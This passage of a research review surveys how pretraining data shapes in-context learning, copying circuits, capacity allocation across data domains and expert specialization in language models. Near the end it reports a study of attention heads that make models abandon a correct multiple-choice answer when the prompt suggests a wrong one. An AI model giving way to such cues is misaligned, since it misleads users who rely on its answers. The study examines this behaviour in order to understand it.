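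Exact repetition may not be the main source of few-shot learning in the training text. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) tests the importance of phrases in the same context that follow a similar template, such as "Oslo is the capital of Norway" and "Lima is the capital of Peru". Removing these structures from real pretraining data significantly reduced few-shot performance. They mattered more than repeated token sequences or long-range dependency. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. They had already been trained before the experiment, so the results are better evidence of what further training needs to maintain or improve few-shot learning than of how the ability first arises.

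This result complicates predictions based on burstiness. Frequency and reliability count identical tokens, so they don't capture most of what makes the two sentences about capitals useful to a learner. A corpus could score low on both measures and still teach a model to follow examples.

### Recognizing a task and learning it

Competition between memorizing and generalizing has a rough counterpart in language models. In *Investigating the Pre-training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) distinguish task recognition, in which a model uses the examples only to identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it works out the answer from the examples.

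The researchers measured recognition and learning on 16 classification datasets by changing the labels in the prompt. Random labels remove any useful link between inputs and answers, so the model's accuracy reflects recognition. Replacing labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols hides the familiar answers but preserves the link, so accuracy reflects learning. The researchers tested models from several families, with up to 65 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during pretraining.

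Competition between recognition and learning here means that one rose and the other fell between neighbouring checkpoints, each by more than one percentage point. Its intensity is the fall divided by the rise. If recognition gains four points while learning loses two, the intensity is 0.5. Across ten models, average intensity had a correlation of $-0.714$ with final few-shot accuracy.

The evidence for competition is weaker than this correlation suggests. If the two accuracies fluctuated independently, they would move in opposite directions about half the time. For Pythia-6.9B, the share of intervals with competition rose from 12.5% with 8 checkpoints to 37.5% with 16 and 53% with 32. Noise could produce this rise, because the underlying improvement between two checkpoints shrinks as they get closer together. Six of the ten models were Pythia models of different sizes, and the larger ones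 generally had less intense competition, so size may explain part of the correlation.

Wang and colleagues also combined the predictions of two Pythia-1B checkpoints, one the best at recognition and the other the best at learning. Average accuracy rose from 45% for the ordinary model to 56%, compared with 53% for Pythia-12B. This gain would be expected if no single checkpoint was best at both, but combining models often improves accuracy even when their abilities do not compete.

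Other results only partly match the small-model experiments. Models trained on more data showed competition later, which Wang and colleagues attribute to having more knowledge to memorize. Gibson and colleagues' networks likewise took longer to memorize a longer list of chains. However, the language models also differed in their data mixtures and optimizer settings. CrystalCoder-7B, which trained first on general text and then increasingly on code, showed less competition in its later phases than Amber-7B, but that comparison has the same weakness.

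Size seems to have the opposite effect in language models. Wider networks trained on synthetic data tended to memorize more. Wang and colleagues summarize earlier work on language models in which task recognition appears at 350 million parameters, while task learning often appears only with billions. The two comparisons do not test quite the same thing, because a large language model can get better at learning from examples without relying less on stored knowledge, whereas a network trained on Markov sequences has to use one or the other to predict each sequence.

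### Repeated data and long training

In the recall task, repetition within the context made learning up to four times faster, and repeated data made it up to twice as fast. Both carried a risk of overfitting. With heavy in-context repetition, for example, a network can succeed by choosing the most frequent value in the context, and this shortcut fails when every value occurs once. Zucchet and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that repeated data also causes overfitting in the pretraining of large language models.

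Several synthetic networks lost in-context learning after long training. Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model showed a related but milder change, in which many heads' prefix-matching scores rose suddenly and then declined. At the end of training, the model still copied about three times as accurately as the HAPAX model, so the fall in individual scores did not mean that the ability had disappeared. The model was trained on 41.7 billion tokens, far fewer than current large models are trained on, and could still lose the ability with longer training.

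### How each finding transfers

In the table, "changed" means that the effect occurs on natural text in a different form or under different conditions. "Untested" means that none of the natural-text experiments described here tests the finding directly.

| Small-model finding | On natural text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying develops only if the training signal contains enough repeated pairs | Confirmed | Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads with very short windows or too few repeats; HAPAX sharply reduced copying |
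| A boundary in frequency and reliability predicts whether induction heads form | Changed | Heads form in CC-100 well below the boundary fitted to artificial text |
| In-context repetition brings induction forward | Changed | Heads grow faster and stronger, with no significant shift in onset |
| Longer contexts delay induction | Reversed, counted in updates | Longer windows also supply more tokens and more repeats |
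| Induction heads account for in-context learning | Changed | They are vital for arbitrary sequences, but many few-shot abilities survive with much weaker ones |
| Memorizing and generalizing compete during training | Confirmed, but weakly | Wang and colleagues found opposite movements in recognition and learning, some of which may be noise |
| Larger networks memorize more | Reversed, on a looser test | Task learning becomes more prominent in larger language models |
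| Long training can remove in-context learning | Changed | Prefix-matching scores decline, but copying remains |
| Repeated data leads to overfitting | Confirmed | Researchers have observed it in language-model pretraining |
| Repeated data temporarily speeds up the learning of attention | Untested | |
| The number of training tasks decides between memorizing and generalizing | Untested | Web text has no agreed list of tasks |
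| Zipfian skew lets copying and recall coexist | Untested | |
| A hybrid of recall and copying replaces pure copying | Untested | |

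## How one model can cross different thresholds for different parts of its data

The thresholds in the Markov and regression experiments apply to networks trained on one kind of data. A language model trains on many kinds, so it could be above a threshold for one kind and below it for another. If so, the by-domain view could be true of a single model.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for such thresholds by mixing invented biographies into web text. Each biography gives a fictional person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and its wording and sentence order change every time the model sees it. The mixing ratio $r$ is the share of training tokens that comes from the biographies. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, prompted them with openings such as "Gracie Tessa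 Howell's birthplace is", and counted exact answers. The attributes are random and the prompt does not contain the answer, so a model can only answer by recall.

The table shows the average accuracy over three runs of 70-million-parameter models trained on 32 billion tokens from a mixture containing 320,000 biographies. Random guessing scores about 0.4%.

| Mixing ratio | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
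|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. At a fixed ratio, accuracy also stayed near zero up to a critical model size, then climbed quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was smaller when the ratio was higher.

Longer training did not help at low ratios. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens at a ratio of 0.2. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, yet the model recalled almost nothing. They also measured how long models took to reach 40% accuracy at higher ratios and fitted an exponential curve to the results. At a ratio of 0.25, the time required was more than twice what the curve predicted. Recall might still emerge eventually, but the training time soon becomes impractical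 as the ratio falls.

Accuracy on procedures jumps in the same way. The researchers took OpenWebMath, a corpus of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked calculations of the slope between two random points. They mixed this corpus with general web text. Accuracy on slope problems jumped at a critical mixing ratio and a critical model size. In a typical run, a model was trained on less than 5% of the 99 million possible problems but solved 60% of a random sample, so it cannot have relied only on stored answers.

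In another task, a 70-million-parameter model had to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99. It reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples. Always answering 99 would score about 26%, so that shortcut does not explain the result.

### Capacity allocation

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited storage. A network of a given size can hold only so much information, and its total loss is lowest when each bit of storage goes where it reduces the loss most. If the biographies are equally common, each bit used for them reduces the loss by the same amount. Web text has diminishing returns, because the first bits capture very common patterns and later bits capture rarer ones. A small network therefore achieves the lowest loss by using all its storage for web text. Once a network is large enough, another bit of web text would reduce the loss less than a bit of biography,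 so the network achieves a lower loss by storing biographies too.

In simplified form, let $M$ be the network's capacity and $m$ the part used for biographies. Each stored bit of biography lowers the biography loss by $p$, the frequency of each fact within the biography data. The web loss is a constant plus a power of the remaining capacity. The total loss is then

$$L(m) = r\,(B - pm) + (1-r)\left[C + A\,(M-m)^{-\alpha}\right],$$

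where $B$ is the biography loss when the network stores no biographies. The first bit of biography saves $rp$. It also takes capacity from web text, which costs $(1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The saving exceeds the cost when

$$\frac{r}{1-r} > \frac{\alpha A}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

If the first bit is not worth storing, no later bit is either, because each additional bit displaces more valuable web patterns than the one before it did. Accuracy therefore stays near zero below the threshold instead of rising in proportion to $r$.

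Suppose, for example, that $\alpha = 0.3$ and the critical ratio is 0.30 at size $M$. The left side of the inequality is then $0.30/0.70 \approx 0.43$. Doubling $M$ divides the right side by $2^{1.3} \approx 2.46$, which gives 0.174, so the new critical ratio is $0.174/1.174 \approx 0.15$. This agrees with the paper's theorem, which also uses $r/(1-r)$. Gu and colleagues then simplify the theorem to $r \propto 1/(p\,M^{\alpha+1})$, which is accurate only when $r$ is small and would give 0.12 here.

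The theorem also gives the ratio at which an ideal learner would know all the facts. If the facts fill a tenth of the capacity, recall in this example would begin at a ratio of 0.30 and be complete by 0.33. A tenth is realistic for the 70-million-parameter experiment, because the biographies contain roughly 15 million bits and the model can hold 140 million, at the two bits per parameter that Gu and colleagues cite from earlier work. Yet accuracy was only 58% at a ratio of 0.45. The theory explains why recall starts late but not why it then rises so gradually. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the theorem assumes unlimited training.

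### Thresholds apply to items more than to domains

A small domain can be above the threshold if it repeats a few facts often enough, because the inequality contains the product $rp$, which is roughly how often a single fact occurs in the whole mixture. This matters because a domain's share of a real corpus can be far below a critical ratio of 0.3. Wikipedia, for example, supplies less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, an open language model.

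Gu and colleagues tested this by discarding biographies while keeping the mixing ratio at 0.2. A 410-million-parameter model trained on all 1.28 million biographies did no better than guessing. When they kept 720,000, so that each one appeared more often, accuracy on those rose to 40%. With 800,000, it was 1%. Biographies made up the same share of the training text in all three runs, so a domain's share alone does not determine whether a model learns its facts.

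The theory also predicts that the minimum frequency of a learnable fact falls as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The researchers divided 10,000 biographies into groups that appeared at different rates, then found the lowest rate at which models of each size recalled at least 80% of the facts. The fitted exponent was 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 they predicted from the models' loss on web text. Larger models in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families could also generally answer questions about more obscure subjects. That comparison used Wikipedia page views as a rough substitute for frequency in the training data.

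Domains made up of many different items should therefore improve smoothly. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, extend capacity allocation to several domains. They assume that training minimizes

$$\sum_i \eta_i\left(C_i + \frac{A_i}{m_i^{a_i}}\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i m_i \le M,$$

where $\eta_i$ is the weight of domain $i$ in the mixture and $m_i$ is the capacity used for it. Under this assumption every domain gets some capacity, because the first units used for it reduce its loss enormously. If two domains are equally difficult and both exponents are 0.3, a domain with 10% of the tokens gets about 16% of the capacity. A model's loss on code as a whole could then fall gradually while individual facts and procedures within the code cross their thresholds one by one.

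Li and colleagues measured how loss on mathematics and general knowledge improved with model size. For mathematics, moving from a small to a large model improved the loss 2.4 times as much as moving from a small to a medium one, compared with 4.3 times as much for general knowledge. They infer that the division of capacity changes as models grow. The evidence is indirect, since different exponents for the two domains could also produce different ratios.

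The order and weighting of the training data matter too. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) compares runs that all used 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge text and 3.75 billion of mathematics. The final score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, was 36.6% when mathematics came last and 0.8% when it came first, because the model then lost the skill during the later training on knowledge. Mixing the two throughout gave 27.7%, and doubling the weight of mathematics in the loss raised this to 38.6% without lowering the score on a knowledge test. In the capacity formula, doubling the weight is equivalent to raising the share of mathematics from 12.5% to 22%. The theory does not include forgetting, so it does not cover the effect of order.

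### Choosing between methods within one network

A network that has learned different methods for different data must also apply the right one to each input. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested this with linear functions of 20 numbers. Half of the training sequences used dense functions, in which all 20 coefficients were nonzero, and half used sparse functions, in which only two were. The best method differs between the two types. Sixteen examples are too few to determine 20 unknown coefficients, but when the function is sparse, a method that assumes most coefficients are zero can find the two nonzero ones.

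A 12-layer transformer trained on this mixture did about as well on each kind of function as transformers trained on that kind alone. Transformers trained only on sparse functions did badly on dense ones, and vice versa. The mixed transformer therefore used whichever method suited the examples in its context, as the by-domain view predicts. Smaller transformers did this less well. One with 1.2 million parameters did about as well on dense functions as the standard 9.5-million-parameter one, but much worse on sparse functions.

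On functions with about four nonzero coefficients, which were absent from training, the mixed network's predictions fell between those of the two specialized networks. An ideal predictor built only for the two training classes would treat these functions as dense, because the examples contained no noise and a few of them would rule out any function with two nonzero coefficients. The network therefore selected between methods only approximately, and it blended them on inputs that fitted neither class well.

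A network trained on straight lines and sine waves predicted both well, but it could not combine methods more generally. Its predictions were erratic for sums of a line and a sine wave when both contributed substantially. It also failed on sine waves with frequencies that were extremely rare in training.

Yadlowsky and colleagues did not examine how the model switches between classes of function. A single procedure could produce the switching, without two separate circuits, by weighting each class according to how well it fits the examples. They tried to train a version that used discrete tokens, as language models do, but its loss barely fell.

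### When one solution covers tasks outside training

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that training on part of a task space can produce a method that works on the rest. Each task was again a linear function, with its coefficients given by a direction in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed direction, where an angle of 180° would include every direction.

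Below about 120°, the transformers became specialists that did well on new tasks within the training range and badly on distant ones. They also needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, because they could rule out directions outside the range. Above 120°, they performed about equally well on all tasks, even those opposite the center of the training range. The threshold was the same for networks with two, three and ten layers. Noise in the examples moved it to about 135°.

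Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and found three regimes. With few tasks, the networks did poorly on new tasks both inside and outside the training range. With many tasks from a narrow range, they generalized only within that range, and with many tasks from a wide range, they generalized to all directions. The number of tasks is therefore not enough to measure diversity, because a network trained on a thousand similar tasks can still fail on different ones.

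The networks filled a smaller gap than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of a fixed one. In three dimensions the share is only 75%, yet the threshold was still around 120°, so the share of tasks covered does not explain the threshold. All the tasks were also linear, whereas Yadlowsky and colleagues tested their networks on new kinds of function.

### The argument from shared weights

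The generalist networks are a problem for the by-domain view, which assumes that a model's method for a kind of text depends on the statistics of that text. In a standard transformer, every training token updates the same weights. If repetitive source code causes induction heads to form, the model can also use those heads when it processes a novel, so the statistics of a kind of text need not determine how the model processes it.

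Gu and colleagues' theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that the two domains contain no overlapping information. The assumption is reasonable for random facts, since web text does not help anyone guess an invented person's birthplace. It is less reasonable for copying, which works the same way in code and prose. A shared circuit reduces the loss wherever it is useful. If it takes up $k$ units of capacity and saves $g_s$ bits per token on subdistribution $s$, which has a share $r_s$ of the training tokens, it is worth learning when

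$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_s r_s\,g_s > v,$$

where $v$ is the saving from the best alternative use of one unit.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that code is 5% of the tokens, and that copying saves 0.4 bits per token on code but only 0.02 on other text. Code contributes $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.020$ to the sum, and other text contributes $0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.019$. If the circuit is worth the capacity it uses only when the sum exceeds 0.03, neither contribution is enough alone, but their total of 0.039 is. Sharing a circuit in this way could help explain why induction heads formed in models trained on CC-100, where average repetition is low but some windows are much more repetitive.

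The objection also affects how to interpret the biography experiments, because Gu and colleagues measured what the models learned, not which circuit produced the answers. A model above the threshold might recall biographies with the same components it uses to recall facts from web text. Crossing the threshold would then change what the model can recall without adding a mechanism.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that models reuse components across very different data. They briefly trained a model on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a partner but pairs may cross, as in "([)]", and then trained it on web text. Training on brackets lowered the final loss on web text more than training on the same amount of extra web text did. The researchers then identified the attention heads that mattered for brackets and tested a version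 of the final model that kept only those heads. They report that the heads were still crucial for judging whether sentences are grammatical.

One result in the same study is less favourable to sharing. Initial training on strings written twice, such as "123123", did not reduce the loss on web text at any length of training. Practice at copying should have helped if it had produced a circuit that transfers. However, Hu and colleagues suggest that the task is poor preparation because transformers may learn it in a way that does not extend to longer strings.

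Sharing can also be partial. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training models first on abstract structured data helped in every domain, but through different parts of the network. Keeping only the attention layers from this stage helped most with Java code, while keeping only the MLP blocks helped most with Wikipedia and general web text. Keeping both worked better for documented code and informal mathematics, which mix language with formal structure.

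A model need not use a circuit everywhere it is available. Training favours suppressing copying where it makes predictions worse, and Yadlowsky and colleagues showed that a transformer can use its context to select a method.

### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

The two accounts make different predictions when only one kind of text provides a training signal for copying. Researchers could train four models on the same mixture of code and prose, adapting the loss masking that Şahin and colleagues used for HAPAX. Masking would remove the copying signal from code for one model, from prose for another, from both for the third and from neither for the fourth, without changing the training text. The researchers would then insert repeated invented names into new code and prose and measure how often each model copied them.

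| Text that rewards copying during training | Prediction if local statistics fix the mechanism | Prediction if the mechanism is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Code and prose | Copies in both | Copies in both |
| Code only | Copies in code only | Copies in both |
| Prose only | Copies in prose only | Copies in both |
| Neither | Copies in neither | Copies in neither |

The original HAPAX rule would bias the result because it penalizes copying and could teach the model to suppress it in the masked text. Masking every token that follows a repeated one would remove the signal both for and against copying. The masked domain would then provide less training overall, so the researchers would also need control models with the same number of tokens masked at random.

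An intermediate result is possible. Suppose one model is rewarded for copying only in code, and another is rewarded for copying in both code and prose. If the first copied half as often in prose as the second, about half of the copying in prose would have transferred from code. The proportion could depend on model size, because a small model gains more from sharing a circuit than a large one with spare capacity. A model that copied only in code would support the by-domain view of behaviour, but it might still have a single copying circuit and a mechanism that suppresses it in prose.

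## Which parts of a pretrained model respond to which kinds of text

That experiment would require training new models. In existing models, researchers can measure how much each component contributes to predictions on code, prose or another kind of text. Some methods only record or estimate what a component does. Others change the component and record the effect on the output, which is better evidence that the model depends on it.

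### Copying and recall heads on code

A very small language model provides the most direct comparison of copying and recall on code. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks, trained on part of The Pile. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads. Most of the others are multigram heads, which complete common token sequences from memory, including sequences with gaps.

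The refined local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights of a component have to be set. Suppose that all weights outside one head stay fixed. The nearby settings of the head's weights that keep the loss within a tolerance $t$ of its trained value fill some volume $V(t)$. Halving the tolerance shrinks this volume, and the coefficient is the number of times that the volume halves:

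$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

Each direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to $\lambda$, because halving $t$ shrinks the range in that direction by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. A direction in which the loss does not change adds nothing, so a head with 20 quadratic directions and any number of flat ones has a coefficient of 10.

The volume is impossible to calculate for a real network, so Wang and colleagues let the head's weights wander randomly around their trained values $w^*$ and use the average rise in loss:

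$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl[\langle \ell(w)\rangle - \ell(w^*)\bigr],$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $\beta$ controls how strongly the wandering avoids weights with a high loss. The coefficient is "refined" because it covers the weights of one component and because the loss $\ell$ can come from any data, such as code alone.

On general training text, the two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient. On code from GitHub, the induction heads mattered more and the second-layer multigram heads less. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, because code often repeats its syntax and variable names, while many of the phrases that multigram heads store are rare in code. One induction head also had a much higher coefficient on code than the other. Because the method makes only small changes to weights, the researchers then disabled each of these heads in turn. Disabling the head with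 the higher coefficient on code hurt the model's predictions most on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

The result is consistent with the model mixing copying and recall in proportions that depend on the kind of text. The coefficients don't give those proportions, because they reflect how much information a head's weights hold about the data, not how much the head contributes to a prediction. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values. The model also had no MLP blocks, where larger models could do much of their recall, so it had to store its phrases in attention heads.

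The same model closes nested and non-nested brackets differently. One second-layer head specializes in closing brackets. When brackets are nested, this head relies on multigram heads in the first layer, and replacing what it receives from them raises the loss. When brackets are not nested, the replacement has little effect by the end of training. A researcher who tested only non-nested brackets would therefore find a smaller circuit.

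### Giving some data more weight

Susceptibilities estimate how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one kind of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, imagine replacing a small share $h$ of the training distribution $q$ with other data $q'$, such as code or legal text. The susceptibility of a component $C$ is

$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi_C,\; L_{q'} - L_q\bigr).$$

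Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in the ordinary loss when the weights of $C$ move away from their trained values and all others stay fixed, and $L_{q'}$ and $L_q$ are the losses on the new and the original data. Researchers can estimate the right-hand side without training on the new mixture, by sampling many slightly perturbed copies of a trained model and calculating how the two quantities vary together.

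Researchers can also calculate a susceptibility for a single token in its context. Suppose changes to a head that harm prediction in general also make "Jordan" less likely after a second "Michael". The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict "Jordan". A positive susceptibility suggests that the head lowers the token's probability.

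Baker and colleagues calculated these values for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, in a two-layer model with three million parameters, and looked for the main patterns across tokens and heads. The largest pattern was shared by all heads and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mainly separated tokens that start words from tokens that end them. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. Induction heads and the heads that supply them favoured the continuation of repeated sequences, while the remaining heads opposed it. For word endings, the roles were reversed. The split appeared in all four training runs they examined.

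The split could still be important despite its small share of the variance, because variance in susceptibility does not measure influence on predictions. Baker and colleagues also found that susceptibilities hardly correlate with the effect of disabling a head. They take this as a sign that the measure adds new information, but it also means that measuring susceptibilities cannot replace ablating heads.

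*Patterning* (2026) provides a stronger check by changing the data and retraining the three-million-parameter model, with repeated patterns suppressed, left alone or amplified in different runs. Susceptibility to these patterns rose earlier and more steeply in the runs that amplified them. The measure therefore responds to the training data in the expected direction, at least at this size.

### Tokens that the model treats alike

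In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model. They took 60,000 tokens, with their contexts, from each of 13 parts of The Pile, including code, scientific papers and legal documents. For each token, they computed one susceptibility per attention head. They then grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities and found 510 groups.

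Many groups reflect what a token does in its context. An asterisk falls into one set of groups when it means multiplication and into another when it marks emphasis. An opening parenthesis after a function name is grouped separately from one that introduces an option in a multiple-choice question. Closing quotation marks in prose are mostly grouped separately from those in code and HTML. Different tokens with similar roles can also share a group. One group contains "will", "must", "should" and "would", and another contains letters used as variables after a multiplication sign.

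Some of the groups are specific to one kind of text, such as the names inside HTML closing tags, while others, such as prepositions and the names of months, are not. The groups therefore match the function of individual tokens more closely than the source of the document, as expected from the small-model experiments on frequency and burstiness.

However, two groups need not be two circuits, because the same heads could produce different lists by contributing to each group in different proportions. The grouping also depends partly on judgement, since a language model wrote the labels and the researchers then reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their members.

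To see whether the groups exist in larger models, Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the same tokens in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens from one group stayed closer together than random sets of tokens did. When the researchers searched for groups from scratch in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. The groups may be less distinct in larger models, but sampling also becomes harder and noisier as the number of weights grows. Gordon and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated the method at frontier scale.

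### The same repetition from different heads

Tokens compared by their susceptibilities differ in both context and identity. Mahaut and Franzon compared natural openings with doubled phrases that led to the same loop, which kept the output fixed. To find the openings, they cut 16,000 sentences from The Pile to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue each one with the most probable token at every step. In 82% of cases, the model ended up repeating a phrase.

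When a loop followed a natural opening, the model assigned a high probability to the repeated phrase from the first cycle, whereas after a doubled phrase its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. The two heads that contributed in both cases peaked in the natural case only at the second cycle, when the context contained enough repetition to copy. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first repetitions trigger the copying behaviour. If so, the model changes mechanism within a single continuation, and we could not detect the change from the domain or the output.

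When the prompt already contained several repetitions, choosing tokens at random from the more probable ones rarely stopped the model from repeating itself, after either doubled phrases or natural openings. This sampling did change which words the model repeated after natural openings, but much less so after doubled phrases.

Mahaut and Franzon's evidence about heads comes from a trained linear readout that converts each head's output into token scores. They compared the score of the token that continues the loop with the highest score among the other tokens. They did not disable any heads, so they did not test whether the heads affect the loop. A head specific to natural openings may have no effect on the loop if later layers cancel or don't use its output.

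The separation also varied with model size. It was weak in Pythia-70M, which relied on the same two heads in both cases. Pythia-6.9B resembled the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision and consider those results less safe to interpret. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but small models may have one mechanism where larger ones have several.

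### The same induction heads on two web corpora

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) examined a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters that trained on FineWeb for 17,600 steps and then on OpenWebText for 8,000. Xu tested every head on random sequences in which a pair of tokens appears once and its first token later appears again. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the pair's second token at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would.

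The same five heads, and no others, passed this test at the end of the FineWeb phase and at the end of the OpenWebText phase. The strength of their attention to the right token hardly changed between the two. Xu also showed that three of these heads matter for copying. The model completed 16% of the random sequences correctly, and disabling any one of the three reduced this by 5 to 10 percentage points.

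Some of the five induction heads should have changed if each corpus produced its own. But FineWeb and OpenWebText are both English web text, so the by-domain view would also predict little change. The second phase was also short, at about half a billion tokens, and the model was already well trained when it began. Xu notes that switching to code, other languages or scientific text might produce a shift that this test could not detect.

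Xu's test used random tokens in both phases, so it shows that the heads kept the ability to find a repeated pair, but not how much the model used them on either corpus. Wang and colleagues' two-layer model used the same induction heads for code and other text, but they mattered more for code. The balance between copying and recall could therefore change even if the set of heads stays the same.

### Expert routing by domain

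In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP block in each layer. Some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, replace this block with many separate ones, called experts, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. If the router sent code to one set of experts and medical text to another, researchers could see the division directly by recording which experts it selected.

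According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), some researchers think the experts specialize in broad domains such as coding or biology, while others think they specialize mostly in surface syntax. The paper argues that they specialize in narrow tasks. For example, in OLMoE, a small open model, one expert works mainly on patents and legal documents, and another closes the braces in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) assigns similarly narrow labels to the 128 experts in one layer of a model, including "Python code syntax and indentation" and "multiple-choice math exam questions and solutions".

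In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that a single label for an expert is usually wrong because each expert handles several unrelated topics. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into features that each tend to have one meaning. For every expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and assigned each to one of about 50 subject groups. On average, an expert's features fell into 11 groups, both in OLMoE and in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The features of an expert with one domain would all fall into one group, and random features would fall into about 17, so experts have only a little thematic coherence. They also found that the router distributed text from different parts of The Pile in roughly the same way.

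They offer two explanations. The first is that unrelated topics can share an expert without interfering because they rarely occur together. The second is that developers usually penalize a router that overuses some experts, so if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject across many experts.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for the division inside the experts. They scored each neuron $i$ on a body of text $D$ by the size of its contribution:

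$$I_i(D) = \Bigl(\sum_{t \in D}\bigl[p(t)\,a_i(t)\bigr]^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\,\|w_i\|,$$

where $p(t)$ is the weight that the router gives the neuron's expert for token $t$, $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $\|w_i\|$ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output when its activation is 1. The score only records activity and does not involve changing the model.

Researchers compared how six open models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, respond to chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. In each layer, they selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random selection. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap largely remained when the researchers considered only tokens that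 occur in all domains, so vocabulary alone does not explain it.

Domain neurons were spread unevenly over mixed experts. For each domain, a minority of experts held more than their share of that domain's neurons. These experts received a larger share of the tokens from that domain than from the others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. This helps reconcile the two camps, because an expert can process text from many domains and still receive more of the text for which it has specialized neurons.

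The format of the text also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form answers on the same subject, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. Any differences found between code and news could therefore come from the text's layout or the task it sets rather than its subject.

Zhou and colleagues deleted half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B, keeping those that scored highest across eleven kinds of text. The model then solved less than 1% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When they chose the neurons using only five kinds of free-form text, the model solved 63% and kept 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice questions. The model evidently depends on different neurons for different tasks, although many neurons serve several tasks.

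This is good evidence of specialization by kind of text, but weaker evidence that the model uses different algorithms. A model needs different neurons to store facts about medicine and facts about programming even if it retrieves both in the same way. The router also chooses only between MLP blocks, so every token still passes through the same attention heads, which the model needs for copying from the context. A model could send code and prose to entirely different experts and still use the same induction circuit to copy variable names in code and surnames in prose.

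### What later training does to pretrained circuits

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it. They fine-tune it on example conversations, adjust it to make some answers more likely than others, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. If these stages built new circuits, studying pretrained models would reveal little about the models people use.

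In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) searched for the attention heads that cause a model to switch from a correct multiple-choice answer to a wrong one when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B." They replaced a head's output with its output on the same question without the cue. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, replacing the outputs of eight heads restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers across four types of cue. Replacing the outputs of random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%.

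The heads were already present after pretraining. Gupta and colleagues copied these heads' query and output weights from a pretrained model into its fully trained version, which then followed cues about as often as before. Later training therefore did not create the behaviour by changing those weights.

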